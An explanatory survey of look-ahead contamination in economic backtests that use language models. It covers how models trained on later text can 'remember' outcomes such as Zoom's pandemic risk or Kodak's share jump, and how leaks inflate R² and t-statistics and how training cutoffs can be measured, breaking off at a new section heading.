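# Look-ahead contamination when language models read historical documents for forecasting tests

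## How a model can already know what a historical document is being used to predict

Economists turn documents into numbers or labels, called text signals, to use in forecasting. They might score a central-bank statement for how tight policy is, or label a headline about a company "good" or "bad", and then test whether the signal would have helped to predict inflation, investment or a share price. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce many of these signals. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, counted 36 papers on language models in finance at the major machine-learning and language-processing conferences in 2023, and 250 in 2025.

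Most of these models learned from text newer than the documents they process. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gives the example of a 2021 statement by the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. A model whose training text runs past 2022 doesn't need to infer from the wording that inflation is coming, because that training text already reported the rise. If the model scores the statement as a warning and inflation follows, the success may be due as much to memory as to reading. Only 26.8% of the 164 papers that Kong and colleagues reviewed acknowledged this problem.

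### Backtests and the information set

A backtest tests a forecasting method on past data as if the forecaster had made each forecast at the time. The economist picks a date, say the end of December 2009, gives the method only what was available on that date, records its forecast for January 2010, compares it with what happened, and repeats the process for the next month. The information set is everything a forecaster could have known on the date of the forecast. A trading rule that uses anything outside the information set has not passed a backtest, even if its returns look good.

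The rule is easy to follow with classical methods, because refitting a regression takes a fraction of a second. The simplest forecast of next month's stock return is the average of all past returns. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its benchmark and recomputes the average every month from the returns known by then. Economists likewise re-estimate a regression's coefficients at each date, because coefficients fitted to data from 1990 to 2020 would let the 2008 crash influence a forecast for 2005. Careful researchers also use the version of each statistic that was available on the forecast date, before later revisions.

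### Pretraining and the training cutoff

A language model is a very large formula for guessing the next piece of a text. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next one:

P_θ(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which developers run an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjust θ so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The model comes to associate words, names and events that often occur together. A newspaper report from 2007 and a history of the financial crisis from 2012 both affect the same parameters, and nothing in the formula separates them by date. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers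 that people prefer. In *Large Language Models*, a guide for economists, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) also count the text from these later stages as training data, which is the right approach for a backtest.

To treat such a model like a regression, an economist would have to pretrain it again for every forecast date. The computing time required rules this out. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of Meta models trained on 2 trillion tokens. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, took about 1.72 million hours of processor time, or roughly 196 years on a single chip. A backtest with 150 monthly forecasts would need 150 such runs. Some groups have trained smaller models with a separate version for each year, but the usual practice is to apply one finished model to every document in the sample, old or new.

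A backtest with a pretrained model needs a cutoff date for the training text as well as for the input. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast for January 2010 that uses returns only through December 2009 but comes from a model trained on data through 2015. The input is valid, but the forecast still depends on six years of data, from 2010 through 2015, that would not have been available at the end of 2009.

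A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training text is supposed to stop. A single model can have more than one. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues give September 2022 as the end of the pretraining text, but some text from later training stages runs to July 2023. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, separates the training-data cutoff from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which its *Claude Fable 5.1* page defines as the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. A backtest needs the training-data cutoff, since even patchy knowledge of an outcome can leak. Only post-cutoff outcomes, those dated after the training-data cutoff, are safe from being remembered. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four of its latest models. An economist who picks one of them in early December 2026 has about five months of safe outcomes, and all earlier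 news, earnings calls and central-bank statements are pre-cutoff.

Look-ahead contamination occurs when later information that a model learned in training affects a signal that should use only what was known at the document's date. It is also called "lookahead bias" or "temporal contamination" in the literature.

### A 2019 earnings call and a pandemic

*Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) gives the best-known illustration. On September 5, 2019, the video-conferencing company Zoom held its quarterly earnings call, in which executives report results to investors. In the opening speech, executives reported strong growth, an improved outlook for the year, and a plan by the bank HSBC to move 290,000 users and 5,500 conference rooms onto Zoom.

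Sarkar and Vafa gave a passage of this speech to the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and instructed it to predict the company's risks for 2020. The output included a security flaw in Zoom's webcam software, which any analyst on the call could have raised since it had come to light in the summer of 2019, but it also included the "COVID-19 pandemic".

In September 2019, an unusually far-sighted analyst might have listed an epidemic among the risks to a business, but nobody could have written that name, because it did not exist yet. The speech contained no hint of the disease, so the phrase can only have come from the model's parameters, which Meta had fitted to text from 2020, 2021 and most of 2022. If the economist had used this output to score Zoom's risks and compared the scores with share prices in 2020, the model would have appeared to show foresight in the backtest.

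The same output included a warning about competition from other video software as "more companies shift to remote work". This is harder to judge, because the wording doesn't show whether the model used later knowledge. Companies were already moving to remote work in 2019, so a forecast made without later knowledge might have included the remark. But the pandemic made remote work far more important, and a model trained on news from 2020 would be more likely to mention it.

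### The routes by which later knowledge enters

The simplest way is for the model to recall the specific outcome. On July 28, 2020, the camera company Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares traded up by roughly 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, point out that training text is likely to include both the announcement and coverage of the jump, so a model learns the two together. They tested a later Meta model, Llama-3.3-70B, with a recall query, a question that gives a name and a date but no document. The query gave only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date July 29, 2020, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". A backtest that gives the same model the loan headline and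 counts its "good news" label as a forecast may be measuring its memory of the outcome.

Language models can also recall facts less sensational than those about Kodak. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the US unemployment rate in each month from 1990 to September 2023, and its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points.

Later knowledge can also change what a model emphasizes without adding any word that reveals it. Supply-chain trouble was a sensible worry in 2019 and became a much more prominent one after 2020. A model trained on text from both periods may mention it more often when processing a 2019 document, though each mention will look reasonable. The shift would show only in how often the topic appears, and the evidence so far is weak. Sarkar and Vafa compared risk lists for 2019 and 2020, with a thousand lists for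 each year. By their figures, the share that mentioned supply chains but neither a pandemic nor a disease outbreak rose only slightly, from 17.5% to 18.6%. This kind of contamination is plausible, but it would be hard to detect even if it were common.

A third possibility is that the model's output reflects a general sense of how a firm or an era turned out, rather than any specific fact about the outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues imagine a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A model trained on text up to that year might label its tone optimistic, while one whose training text includes the crash of 2008 might label the same article negative, because that text discusses the 2007 housing market alongside foreclosures and bank failures. Later events would then influence the label even though the task was to classify tone, not to make a forecast.

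A model can still learn about a firm or country that is left out of its training text. Crises and policy changes affect many markets at once, so text or data about related markets in the same months carries information about the missing one, as Chen and colleagues explain. They call this indirect exposure.

The last route does not require text from after the forecast date, because the choice of what goes into the training text can depend on what happened later. Sarkar and Vafa describe a collection of financial news that covers only firms still in business at some later date. Suppose there are 100 small firms and 100 large ones, and 20 of each have a bad year. All the large firms survive, but 10 of the struggling small ones close. The collection then covers 90 small firms, of which 10 had a bad year, and 100 large firms, of which 20 did. That makes the rate of bad years 11% for small firms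 and 20% for large ones, although the true rate was 20% for both. A model trained on this collection will tend to rate small firms too highly.

How much this matters for real models is unclear. Kong and colleagues connect it with a finding that language models tend to favour the shares of large companies when the evidence conflicts. That preference is the opposite of the one in the worked example, and the amount of text about large companies could explain it equally well. Only 1.2% of the papers in their review mentioned survivorship bias of any kind.

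### Why a clean prompt does not help

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model, here the document plus an instruction. Economists are used to preventing look-ahead by checking their inputs. That would work for a regression with freshly estimated coefficients, but a language model can be contaminated even if its prompt contains nothing from after September 2019. Sarkar and Vafa write a language model as f(X; M), where X is the prompt and M is the information in the training text. Cleaning the prompt changes X, but all four routes run through M, which the developer fixed when training ended and which enters the calculation of every output, whatever the prompt contains. Lopez-Lira and colleagues note that, unlike in ordinary look-ahead errors, the input data are valid and the function that processes them is contaminated.

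An instruction to ignore the future only adds text to the prompt. It can change what the model writes, but it removes nothing from the model's parameters. When Sarkar and Vafa extended the Zoom exercise to a thousand calls from autumn 2019, they told the model to consider only information up to the call, yet some outputs still named COVID-19. More fundamentally, Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that the output alone cannot show whether the model set its later knowledge aside. If the forecast is correct, the model may have reasoned well without that knowledge, or it may have reproduced the answer. A bad forecast may be a failed attempt to reason without it, or an imitation of what a forecaster of the period would have written.

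Some systems also search the web or a document store before they answer, and the search can return pages edited after the date in question. Using archived copies of the pages can fix this problem with the input, but it doesn't remove any later information the model learned in training and stores in its parameters.

### The definition in symbols

Sarkar and Vafa give the definition that later work has taken up. Let Xₜ be the document at time t, Yₜ₊₁ the outcome one period later, and I the information set. The best forecast that anyone could make from the document and the information set is the conditional expectation μ(Xₜ; I) = E[Yₜ₊₁ | Xₜ; I], the outcome to expect on average given both. The actual outcome is this forecast plus an error:

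Yₜ₊₁ = μ(Xₜ; I) + εₜ₊₁

The error ε is the part that nobody could have predicted at the time. In the Kodak case, a reader of the announcement could have expected the shares to rise, and ε is whatever the market did beyond that expectation. By construction, nothing that a forecaster computes from the document and the information set can be correlated with ε. Now write μ̂ for the forecast that the language model actually yields. The forecast is contaminated if

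Cov(μ̂(Xₜ; I), εₜ₊₁) ≠ 0

In words, the model's forecasts move systematically with the surprises. One lucky guess does not count, because the covariance describes the forecasting procedure as a whole. The slides *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) likewise describe the forecast as a function of both the document and the outcome.

Sarkar and Vafa distinguish this from a weaker condition, that the training text contains information from outside the information set (M ⊄ I). Anyone who knows the training cutoff can check the weaker condition by comparing dates. A model can meet it and still produce a harmless signal, for example if its only task is to count the sentences in a document.

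A nonzero covariance does not have to make forecasts better, either. The average squared error of the model's forecast splits into three terms:

E[(Y − μ̂)²] = E[ε²] + E[(μ̂ − μ)²] − 2 Cov(μ̂, ε)

The first term is unavoidable. The second is the penalty for straying from the best honest forecast, and the third is the reward for advance knowledge of the surprise. The contaminated forecast beats the best honest one only where the reward exceeds the penalty. Chen and colleagues found cases where it did not, using models that forecast US stock returns from past returns. They compared versions trained only on earlier data with versions whose training ran past the forecast date, and the later versions had larger errors in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecast horizon. The result may not carry over to text, because a series of numbers contains nothing as easy to recall as "Kodak soared". But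 it shows that a model's having had access to the outcome does not by itself mean its score is too high. Chen and colleagues add that a forecast that breaks the training-data rule is still invalid as a real-time forecast, even when it is less accurate.

The definition is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows μ, so nobody can observe ε. A high score could mean contamination or real skill. Sarkar and Vafa therefore looked for outcomes that are almost entirely unpredictable, such as the results of very close elections.

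### How this differs from benchmark contamination

Developers of language models also worry about leaked answers. The benchmarks they use to measure progress are fixed sets of test questions, which sometimes turn up in the training text. Developers usually respond by searching the training text for these questions. Touvron and colleagues looked for runs of more than ten tokens that a test item shared with Llama 2's training text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 92.2 on items that overlapped almost completely and 80.0 on items with little or no overlap.

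The same search would be of little use on the Zoom call, because the contamination comes from text about the outcome, which can be anywhere in the training text. The full transcript alone would do no harm, since it was public on the day and belongs to the information set. Even if the search found no trace of the transcript, the model would still have learned the news of 2020 from articles that need not share a single sentence with the call.

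Researchers draw this line in different ways. Arunkumar and colleagues regard look-ahead contamination as a temporal form of test-set contamination, which is fair if the outcomes count as part of the test set. Ludwig and colleagues require "no training leakage", meaning no overlap between the model's training text and the researcher's collection of texts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues rightly object that this wording is too narrow, because a model's parameters can encode the outcome even if the model never saw the document. The disagreement matters less in practice, because Ludwig and colleagues advise economists who want to forecast from new documents to evaluate only on documents published after the model's release or its training cutoff, and the outcomes of those documents come later still.

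## Which text measures are exposed, and how much a small leak distorts them

A text measure can be sound in one study and unreliable in another, so an audit should begin with how the economist plans to use it. Suppose a language model scores every Federal Reserve statement since 1994 for how worried it sounds. To find out whether the statements have become gloomier, an economist needs scores that agree with a careful reader's. Testing whether gloomy statements predicted recessions also requires a model whose training data didn't reveal when the recessions happened.

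### Prediction problems and estimation problems

Ludwig and colleagues build their framework on the distinction between prediction and estimation problems. In a prediction problem, the economist uses a document to forecast a linked outcome, such as a share's return after a headline, and reports the average loss, which is the average size of the forecast errors under some scoring rule. In an estimation problem, the economist measures something the document expresses, such as the policy topic of a bill in Congress, and relates it to other variables. A trained person could label each document, but labelling thousands would cost too much, so a model does it.

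Prediction requires "no training leakage". Let Dᵣ be 1 if the economist's sample includes document r and 0 otherwise, let tᵣ record whether the model's training text actually included it, and let ℓᵣ be the loss on the forecast. The condition is

E[ Σᵣ Dᵣ ( P(Tᵣ = tᵣ | Dᵣ = 1) / P(Tᵣ = tᵣ) − 1 ) ℓᵣ ] = 0

The bracketed term measures how much knowing that the economist chose a document changes the odds that the model trained on it. If the sample favors documents from the training text and the model does better on those, the average loss looks too small. Ludwig and colleagues compare this to omitted-variable bias in a regression.

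They describe several designs that meet the condition, but not all of them help with a backtest. The safest uses a model with published, fixed parameters and tests it only on documents that appeared later. Another uses confidential documents, which no public training text could contain. For a backtest, the outcomes must be confidential too. A bank's internal loan memos may be secret, but if newspapers reported a borrower's bankruptcy, the borrower's name is enough for the model to recall it.

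A random sample from a known collection also meets the condition, because the draw doesn't depend on what the developer put in the training text. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of an economist who predicts citation counts for papers published between 2000 and 2020. If the model has memorized the counts for half of those papers, it will have memorized about half of the random sample, and the average loss will correctly describe its performance on that collection. It won't describe performance on next year's papers, which a backtest is meant to estimate. The same is true of a study of every document in a collection, which Ludwig and colleagues say supports only descriptive conclusions.

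Their own tests are easy to misread. GPT-4o predicted from short descriptions whether 10,000 congressional bills from 1973 to 2016 would pass, and it was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. But only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so answering "no" every time would have been slightly more accurate. In a more informative test, GPT-4o was given the first half of each description and reproduced the rest exactly for 344 bills, or 330 when the prompt told it to ignore anything after the bill's introduction. In a similar test on 10,000 headlines from 2019, exact completions rose from 60 to 73 with a date instruction. These completions show that the model had learned the texts, which were public at the time, but not that it had learned the votes or the returns.

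Estimation requires a different safeguard, a validation sample of documents that people have labelled. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label headlines as positive, negative or neutral, using nine prompts for each model, and related the labels to returns. The coefficients varied in size and even in sign across models and prompts. With human labels for a random subset, an economist can measure the model's errors, regress them on the same variables used in the main analysis, and subtract the result from the main coefficient. In simulations with 5,000 bills, 250 human labels made the corrected coefficients nearly unbiased, and 125 gave similar results.

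This correction fixes an average relationship but not the individual labels, so a trading rule that buys after every "good" label would still use the contaminated labels.

### Sorting common measures by their use

Most text signals have a harmless use and an exposed one.

| Text signal | Use that only describes the text | Use that needs a signal free of later knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| News sentiment | Has coverage of a firm become friendlier? | Does good news today predict tomorrow's return? |
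| Expected investment in earnings calls | How do executives describe their spending plans? | Do firms with high scores invest more later? |
| Policy stance in central-bank text | Which statements sound tighter? | Does the score predict inflation or interest rates? |
| Simulated beliefs | None, because no document records the belief | What would this person have forecast at the time? |

News sentiment is the most exposed text measure when the outcome is a share return. Returns are almost entirely unpredictable, and the press reports large ones for individual firms. Gao and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B label 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, bad or neutral, and compared the labels with next-day returns. When they asked the model to recall the direction of returns for the same companies and days, it assigned at least 95% probability to one direction in roughly 23% of cases.

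Expected investment is less exposed, though far from safe. In *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*, Jha, Qian and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to score earnings calls from 2006 to 2020 for managers' planned changes in capital spending. The score correlates strongly with what chief financial officers (CFOs) report in surveys, which supports using it to describe plans. Jha and colleagues also found that it predicts actual investment up to nine quarters ahead, and this claim needs a check for leakage because it is about prediction. Newspapers rarely report a firm's quarterly capital spending, and when Gao and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B's recall of investment, it gave a near-certain answer for only about 0.6% of firm-quarters. Famous cases are more exposed. Amazon's investment jumped in the third quarter of 2020, and the model, given only the company's name and the quarter, put a probability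 of about 0.97 on "up".

Another weakness of policy stance, which Arunkumar and colleagues study, is that it provides few observations. The Federal Reserve's committee normally issues eight statements a year, or 160 in twenty years, and a few recessions and bursts of inflation largely decide the result. Later writers discussed those episodes most, so a model that had memorized only a handful of turning points would look like a good forecaster.

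### Simulated beliefs

Surveys of forecasters and executives are slow and expensive, so economists have begun to ask language models how such people would have answered in the past. Bybee (2023), in *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, found that a GPT model's stock market expectations correlated with those in surveys of individual investors and CFOs. Bybee also compared the model's economic forecasts with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US poll. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) used the same setting with Google's Gemma 2, which forecast fourteen economic quantities from *Wall Street Journal* articles.

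When a language model simulates human forecasters, accuracy can be a sign of contamination. A faithful simulation of a forecaster in early 2008 should miss the crash if the forecaster did. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) note in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* that Bybee's model reproduced some systematic human errors. That counts against simple recall of the outcomes, since a model that recalled them would be right where people were wrong. But the survey's results are public, so the model may have learned the errors too.

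Hansen and colleagues' own simulations are more exposed, because the headline result compares forecasts with actual outcomes. They gave models the background of real forecasters, the data available at the time and the median forecast from past surveys. The simulated forecasts of economic growth and unemployment beat the human ones in 63% to 81% of surveys through 2023. Hansen and colleagues report that their models struggled to recall historical data, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's near-perfect recall of unemployment rates in Lopez-Lira and colleagues' test. Removing the past median forecasts from the prompt raised average errors for economic growth by 53% to 757%, which is evidence against recall, because a model that was simply supplying remembered figures would not have needed those forecasts. The best evidence on whether the models relied on recall is Hansen and colleagues'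 separate test on 2024, after the training cutoff.

Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, chose a target the model could not have memorized. They had GPT-5.4 play the CFO of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They compared its answers with 6,075 real survey responses from 2002 to 2025. The individual responses were never public, and a contract keeps them out of OpenAI's training text, so Graham and colleagues argue that the design meets the no-leakage condition.

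That rules out recall of the answers, but the model could still know how the economy turned out, and this could shape its answers. Graham and colleagues looked at the survey from the first quarter of 2020, with an information cutoff of February 14 in the prompt, and found no early drop in optimism. They acknowledge that this is only one quarter and that they cannot fully rule out indirect contamination. In their results, the model's average optimism varied more from quarter to quarter than the executives' did, with a standard deviation of 9.5 against 6.7. Knowledge of which quarters ended badly could produce that pattern, but so could overreaction to current news.

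The study's strongest protection against hindsight is its comparison of executives within the same quarter. Hindsight about the whole economy affects every simulated executive in that quarter, so most of it cancels out, and the model's scores still tracked which executives were more optimistic. Most of the model's fit also came from the executive's own past answers. On a common sample, the model explained 31% of the variation in responses using those answers alone, against about 10% using a company profile and web search without them. Hindsight about particular firms could remain, but it probably doesn't account for most of the fit.

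### When a description absorbs hindsight

A model asked only to describe a document can still use later knowledge. For example, a newer model might label the 2007 housing article too negatively. How much such errors distort the results depends on whether they are related to the other variables in the analysis.

Some questions leave little room for look-ahead contamination because the answer is usually in the text being labeled. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), for example, uses a model to label whether passages in earnings calls from 2019 to 2025 give evidence that a firm adopted or invested in technologies such as remote work and generative AI. The study argues that its investment labels probably rank firms correctly even if the model is too strict or too lenient overall. That is reasonable as long as the model is equally strict with every firm, but knowledge of later events could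 make it more lenient with some. A model that associates a firm with remote work might accept a vaguer sentence from that firm than from others, and one accepted passage is enough to label a whole call as showing adoption.

Measures of tone are more exposed to a model's knowledge of later events. *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI* (Ferrara, 2026) includes a worked example that measures newspaper sentiment around the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882, which barred Chinese laborers from entering the United States. Suppose an economist wants to know whether the press turned hostile before or after the law. A model that associates Chinese immigrants of that period with exclusion might score an 1881 article as more hostile than its wording supports, and the change in tone would seem to start too early. The economist has made no forecast, but the error is still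 tied to the date of the law being studied.

Changes in language cause a related problem, which *NoLBERT* (2025) calls "lookback bias". In the early 1900s "running a program" meant organizing an event, but by the end of the century it meant executing computer code. A model trained on text from the whole century can confuse the two meanings.

A validation sample should catch that kind of mistake. It is less reliable at catching hindsight, because human labellers also know what happened later. Someone who remembers 2008 may judge the housing article as harshly as the model does, and their agreement would look like accuracy. Labels made during the period are better where they exist. Otherwise, the economist can hide dates and names from the labellers.

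### The contamination equation

Gao and colleagues turn the definition of contamination into an equation:

μ̂ₜ = μ(Xₜ) + γ Lₜ εₜ₊₁

As before, μ̂ is the model's forecast, μ is the best forecast from the document alone, and ε is the surprise. L is the strength of the model's memory of this particular outcome, from 0 for no memory to 1 for complete memory. γ is how much the model uses such memories when it forecasts from a document, also from 0 to 1. L and γ affect the forecast only through their product, γL. For Kodak's jump in July 2020, L is close to 1, but if γ were 0, the label for the loan headline would still be free of contamination because the model would not use the memory.

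Suppose an outcome, such as a stock return, has a variance of 100. The document can predict a part with variance 1, and the rest is an uncorrelated surprise with variance 99. A signal with no look-ahead contamination then has an R² of 1%, meaning that a regression on it explains 1% of the outcome's variance.

Now let the forecast include a small fraction k = γL of every surprise, so that the signal is μ + kε. Its covariance with the outcome is 1 + 99k, because the honest part contributes 1 and the leak contributes k times 99. Its own variance is 1 + 99k². R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

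R² = (1 + 99k)² / [100 × (1 + 99k²)]

With k = 0.01, the covariance is 1.99 and its square is 3.9601. The signal's variance is 1.0099, so the denominator is 100.99 and R² is 3.9%. With k = 0.05, the covariance is 5.95, its square is 35.4025, the denominator is 124.75, and R² is 28.4%. The table also shows the slope from regressing the outcome on the signal and the t-statistic for a backtest of 150 monthly forecasts. Economists usually treat a t-statistic above about 2 as significant.

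| γL | Covariance with outcome | Variance of signal | R² | Slope | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0% | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.01 | 3.9% | 1.97 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 1.25 | 28.4% | 4.77 | 7.7 |

A leak of 1% contributes 0.99 to the covariance, almost as much as all the legitimate information in the document. Leaks therefore distort results most in fields where outcomes are hard to predict. If the predictable and unpredictable parts of the outcome each had a variance of 50, the same two leaks would raise R² only from 50% to 51% and 55%.

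The measured effect of a leak also depends on the accuracy measure. Gao and colleagues show that the expected squared error is Var(ε)(1 − γL)², so a 5% leak reduces it from 99 to about 89. R² computed from the raw forecast errors would be about 11%, compared with 28% from the regression. The regression gives a larger number because it can multiply the weak signal, including the leaked part, by 4.77.

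In practice, models never remember outcomes this evenly. Suppose a model remembers a random tenth of outcomes, and half of the surprise leaks into its forecasts of them. The average leak is still 5%, but R² is about 10% because the signal is much noisier in the remembered cases than in the others. Models probably remember big surprises best, though, and these contribute most to the covariance, which would push R² back up.

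Real leaks into stock forecasts may be much smaller than 5%. Gao and colleagues do not estimate γ, but they tested the direction that the model recalled without any headline. A change of one standard deviation in this recalled direction went with a 0.127-percentage-point higher next-day return, about 3% of the return's standard deviation. Squaring that gives an R² of roughly 0.1%. By similar arithmetic, the headline labels could explain at most about 0.24%, so even a leak this small can matter a great deal.

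The equation assumes that memory always moves the forecast towards the truth, so it cannot represent contamination that makes forecasts worse, as later data did in the cases of Chen and colleagues.

### What happens in a regression

Random errors in a measure usually pull its slope towards zero, but hindsight about the outcome can push it away from zero, as the table shows. The size of the slope can't be used to diagnose a leak, because a slope of 1 could come from a signal with no leak or from a model that has fully recalled the outcome. In the example, the slope peaks at 5.5 when the leak is about 9%, then falls back to exactly 1 when the model reproduces the outcome completely.

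Statistical significance is just as unreliable. With 150 forecasts, the uncontaminated signal has a t-statistic of 1.2, and most economists would drop it, but a 1% leak makes the result publishable. A larger sample makes this worse because it gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Control variables such as past profits and a firm's market valuation can't remove the leak's effect, because anything known at the time is by definition uncorrelated with the surprise. A contaminated signal will therefore appear to add information beyond every standard predictor.

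To isolate the leak, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, compared models from a series with different training cutoffs. They scored each year's headlines twice, once with a model trained only through the previous year and once with the latest model in the series. They then regressed returns on the earlier model's score and on the difference between the two scores. A positive coefficient on the difference means that the later model's extra information helps predict returns. They conclude that look-ahead contamination inflates measured performance.

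Contamination can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose model A captures everything predictable in the documents and has no leak, so its R² is 1%. Model B captures only half of the predictable variance, which would give it an R² of 0.5%, but it also has a 1% leak. In the backtest, B's R² is 4.4%, so it ranks well above A. Newer models usually have later training cutoffs and also interpret text better, so a ranking on old documents cannot separate the two advantages.

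Gao and colleagues point out that contamination depends on the prompt as well as the model. An economist who tries forty prompts on pre-cutoff documents and keeps the one with the best backtest may have picked the prompt that draws most heavily on the model's memory.

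## Finding out which period the model already knows

The developer's stated training cutoff is the obvious starting point, but it is imprecise because it gives a single date for a mixture of sources that end at different times. For at least one widely used model, the stated date is too early.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, distinguish the reported cutoff, which the developer announces, from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that the model matches most closely. They measure the match with perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words of a text:

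perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σₙ log P_θ(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁) )

Researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and computed each model's average perplexity for each month. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Some models were trained on the Pile, a public text collection with a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and their perplexity was lowest for March 2020, as expected. RedPajama's training text included a March 2023 copy, but its perplexity was lowest for mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that training text and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases still contain many old pages, and the duplicate filters missed near-copies.

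Starting a backtest at an effective cutoff of this kind would be a mistake, because the lowest perplexity shows where the training text is densest, and a backtest has to start after the last date of any training text. RedPajama matches 2019 best, but its training text ran into 2023. News articles are more useful for this, because newspapers don't rewrite them every month. For the Pile models, perplexity on *New York Times* articles began to rise in early 2020, when their web text ended. *DatedGPT* applies the same method to one of its own models and finds a steady rise after the 2020 data cutoff. The method requires access to the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

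Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, need only a model's answers. They wrote 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates when the average grade dropped abruptly. Many models had more than one such drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two drops may correspond to separate phases of training, but only the last one matters for a backtest.

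A model's grades usually drop for the last time before its stated cutoff. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its grades fell in September 2023. The dangerous cases are those in which the last drop comes after the stated cutoff. For one version of GPT-3.5, grades fell at the stated cutoff of September 2021 and again in April 2022, which suggests that the model had some knowledge of news from the seven months after its cutoff. Several finance studies that Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite treat everything after September 2021 as safe for older versions of GPT-3.5. The result doesn't show that those versions had the same problem, but it is a good reason to check.

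Training after pretraining could explain such a spillover. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) note in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, that the people who help with this training know about events past the model's cutoff and may pass some of that knowledge on. Lopez-Lira and colleagues see no evidence that this stage extends a model's knowledge. Nobody has traced the cause of the spillover in GPT-3.5.

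### Asking for past values

Lopez-Lira and colleagues ran a more direct test by asking GPT-4o to recall data from unemployment and many other series. For comparison with the earlier period, they also asked about dates from October 2023, the model's stated cutoff, to February 2025.

| What GPT-4o had to supply | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate (average error) | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
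| Inflation (average error) | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| Ten-year Treasury yield (average error) | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| S&P 500 daily close (average error) | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500 daily direction, from the recalled closes | 80.6% right | 45.7% right |
| Month and year of a day's *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines | 90.4% right | 20.7% right |

Recall was better for large companies than for small ones. For shares drawn at random between 2014 and September 2023, the average price error was 3.2% in the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% in the smallest. A boundary measured on large companies may therefore not apply to a backtest on small ones.

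How much a model recalls also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o's recalled prices for Apple were off by 36.4% on average, but by only 5.9% when the prompt included the two previous month-end prices. Lopez-Lira and colleagues correctly conclude that any recall test gives a lower bound, because a different prompt may bring out more. Apple may be a special case, though. Without the earlier prices, GPT-4o's answers were on average 35% too low, as one would expect if it had learned prices adjusted for later share splits. The two earlier prices would then have indicated which scale to use.

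Adding earlier values to the prompt also makes the test easier to pass without any memory. With the previous two days' closes included, the average error for the S&P 500 was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. The errors are similar because the index rarely moves far in a day. The direction of the move separates the two periods much better. GPT-4o got it right 80.8% of the time before the cutoff and 54.4% after.

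### Telling the model to respect a date

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also told GPT-4o to use nothing after December 2010 and asked for GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. When the instruction appeared only in the system message, the standing instructions that come before a user's question, the model put growth on the correct side of 2.5% in 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and in 98.0% of later ones. When the question repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69% of the rest. Accuracy after the model's real training cutoff was 40%, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out in an earlier version of the paper that this rests on only five observations.

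In another test, they asked the model for the S&P 500's close on a given day and told it to use no information from after the previous day. Its average error rose only from 0.61% to 0.81%, though its accuracy on direction fell from 80.6% to 69.6%. So a date instruction can change the answers quite a lot, but lower accuracy doesn't show that the model has ignored what it knows about later events.

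Crane and colleagues got a similar result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked it to forecast the next quarter's figures using only what was available in the middle of the current quarter. Its errors were only modestly larger than when it could use everything it knew, and often slightly smaller than the professional forecasters' errors.

### Recall that blurs one date into another

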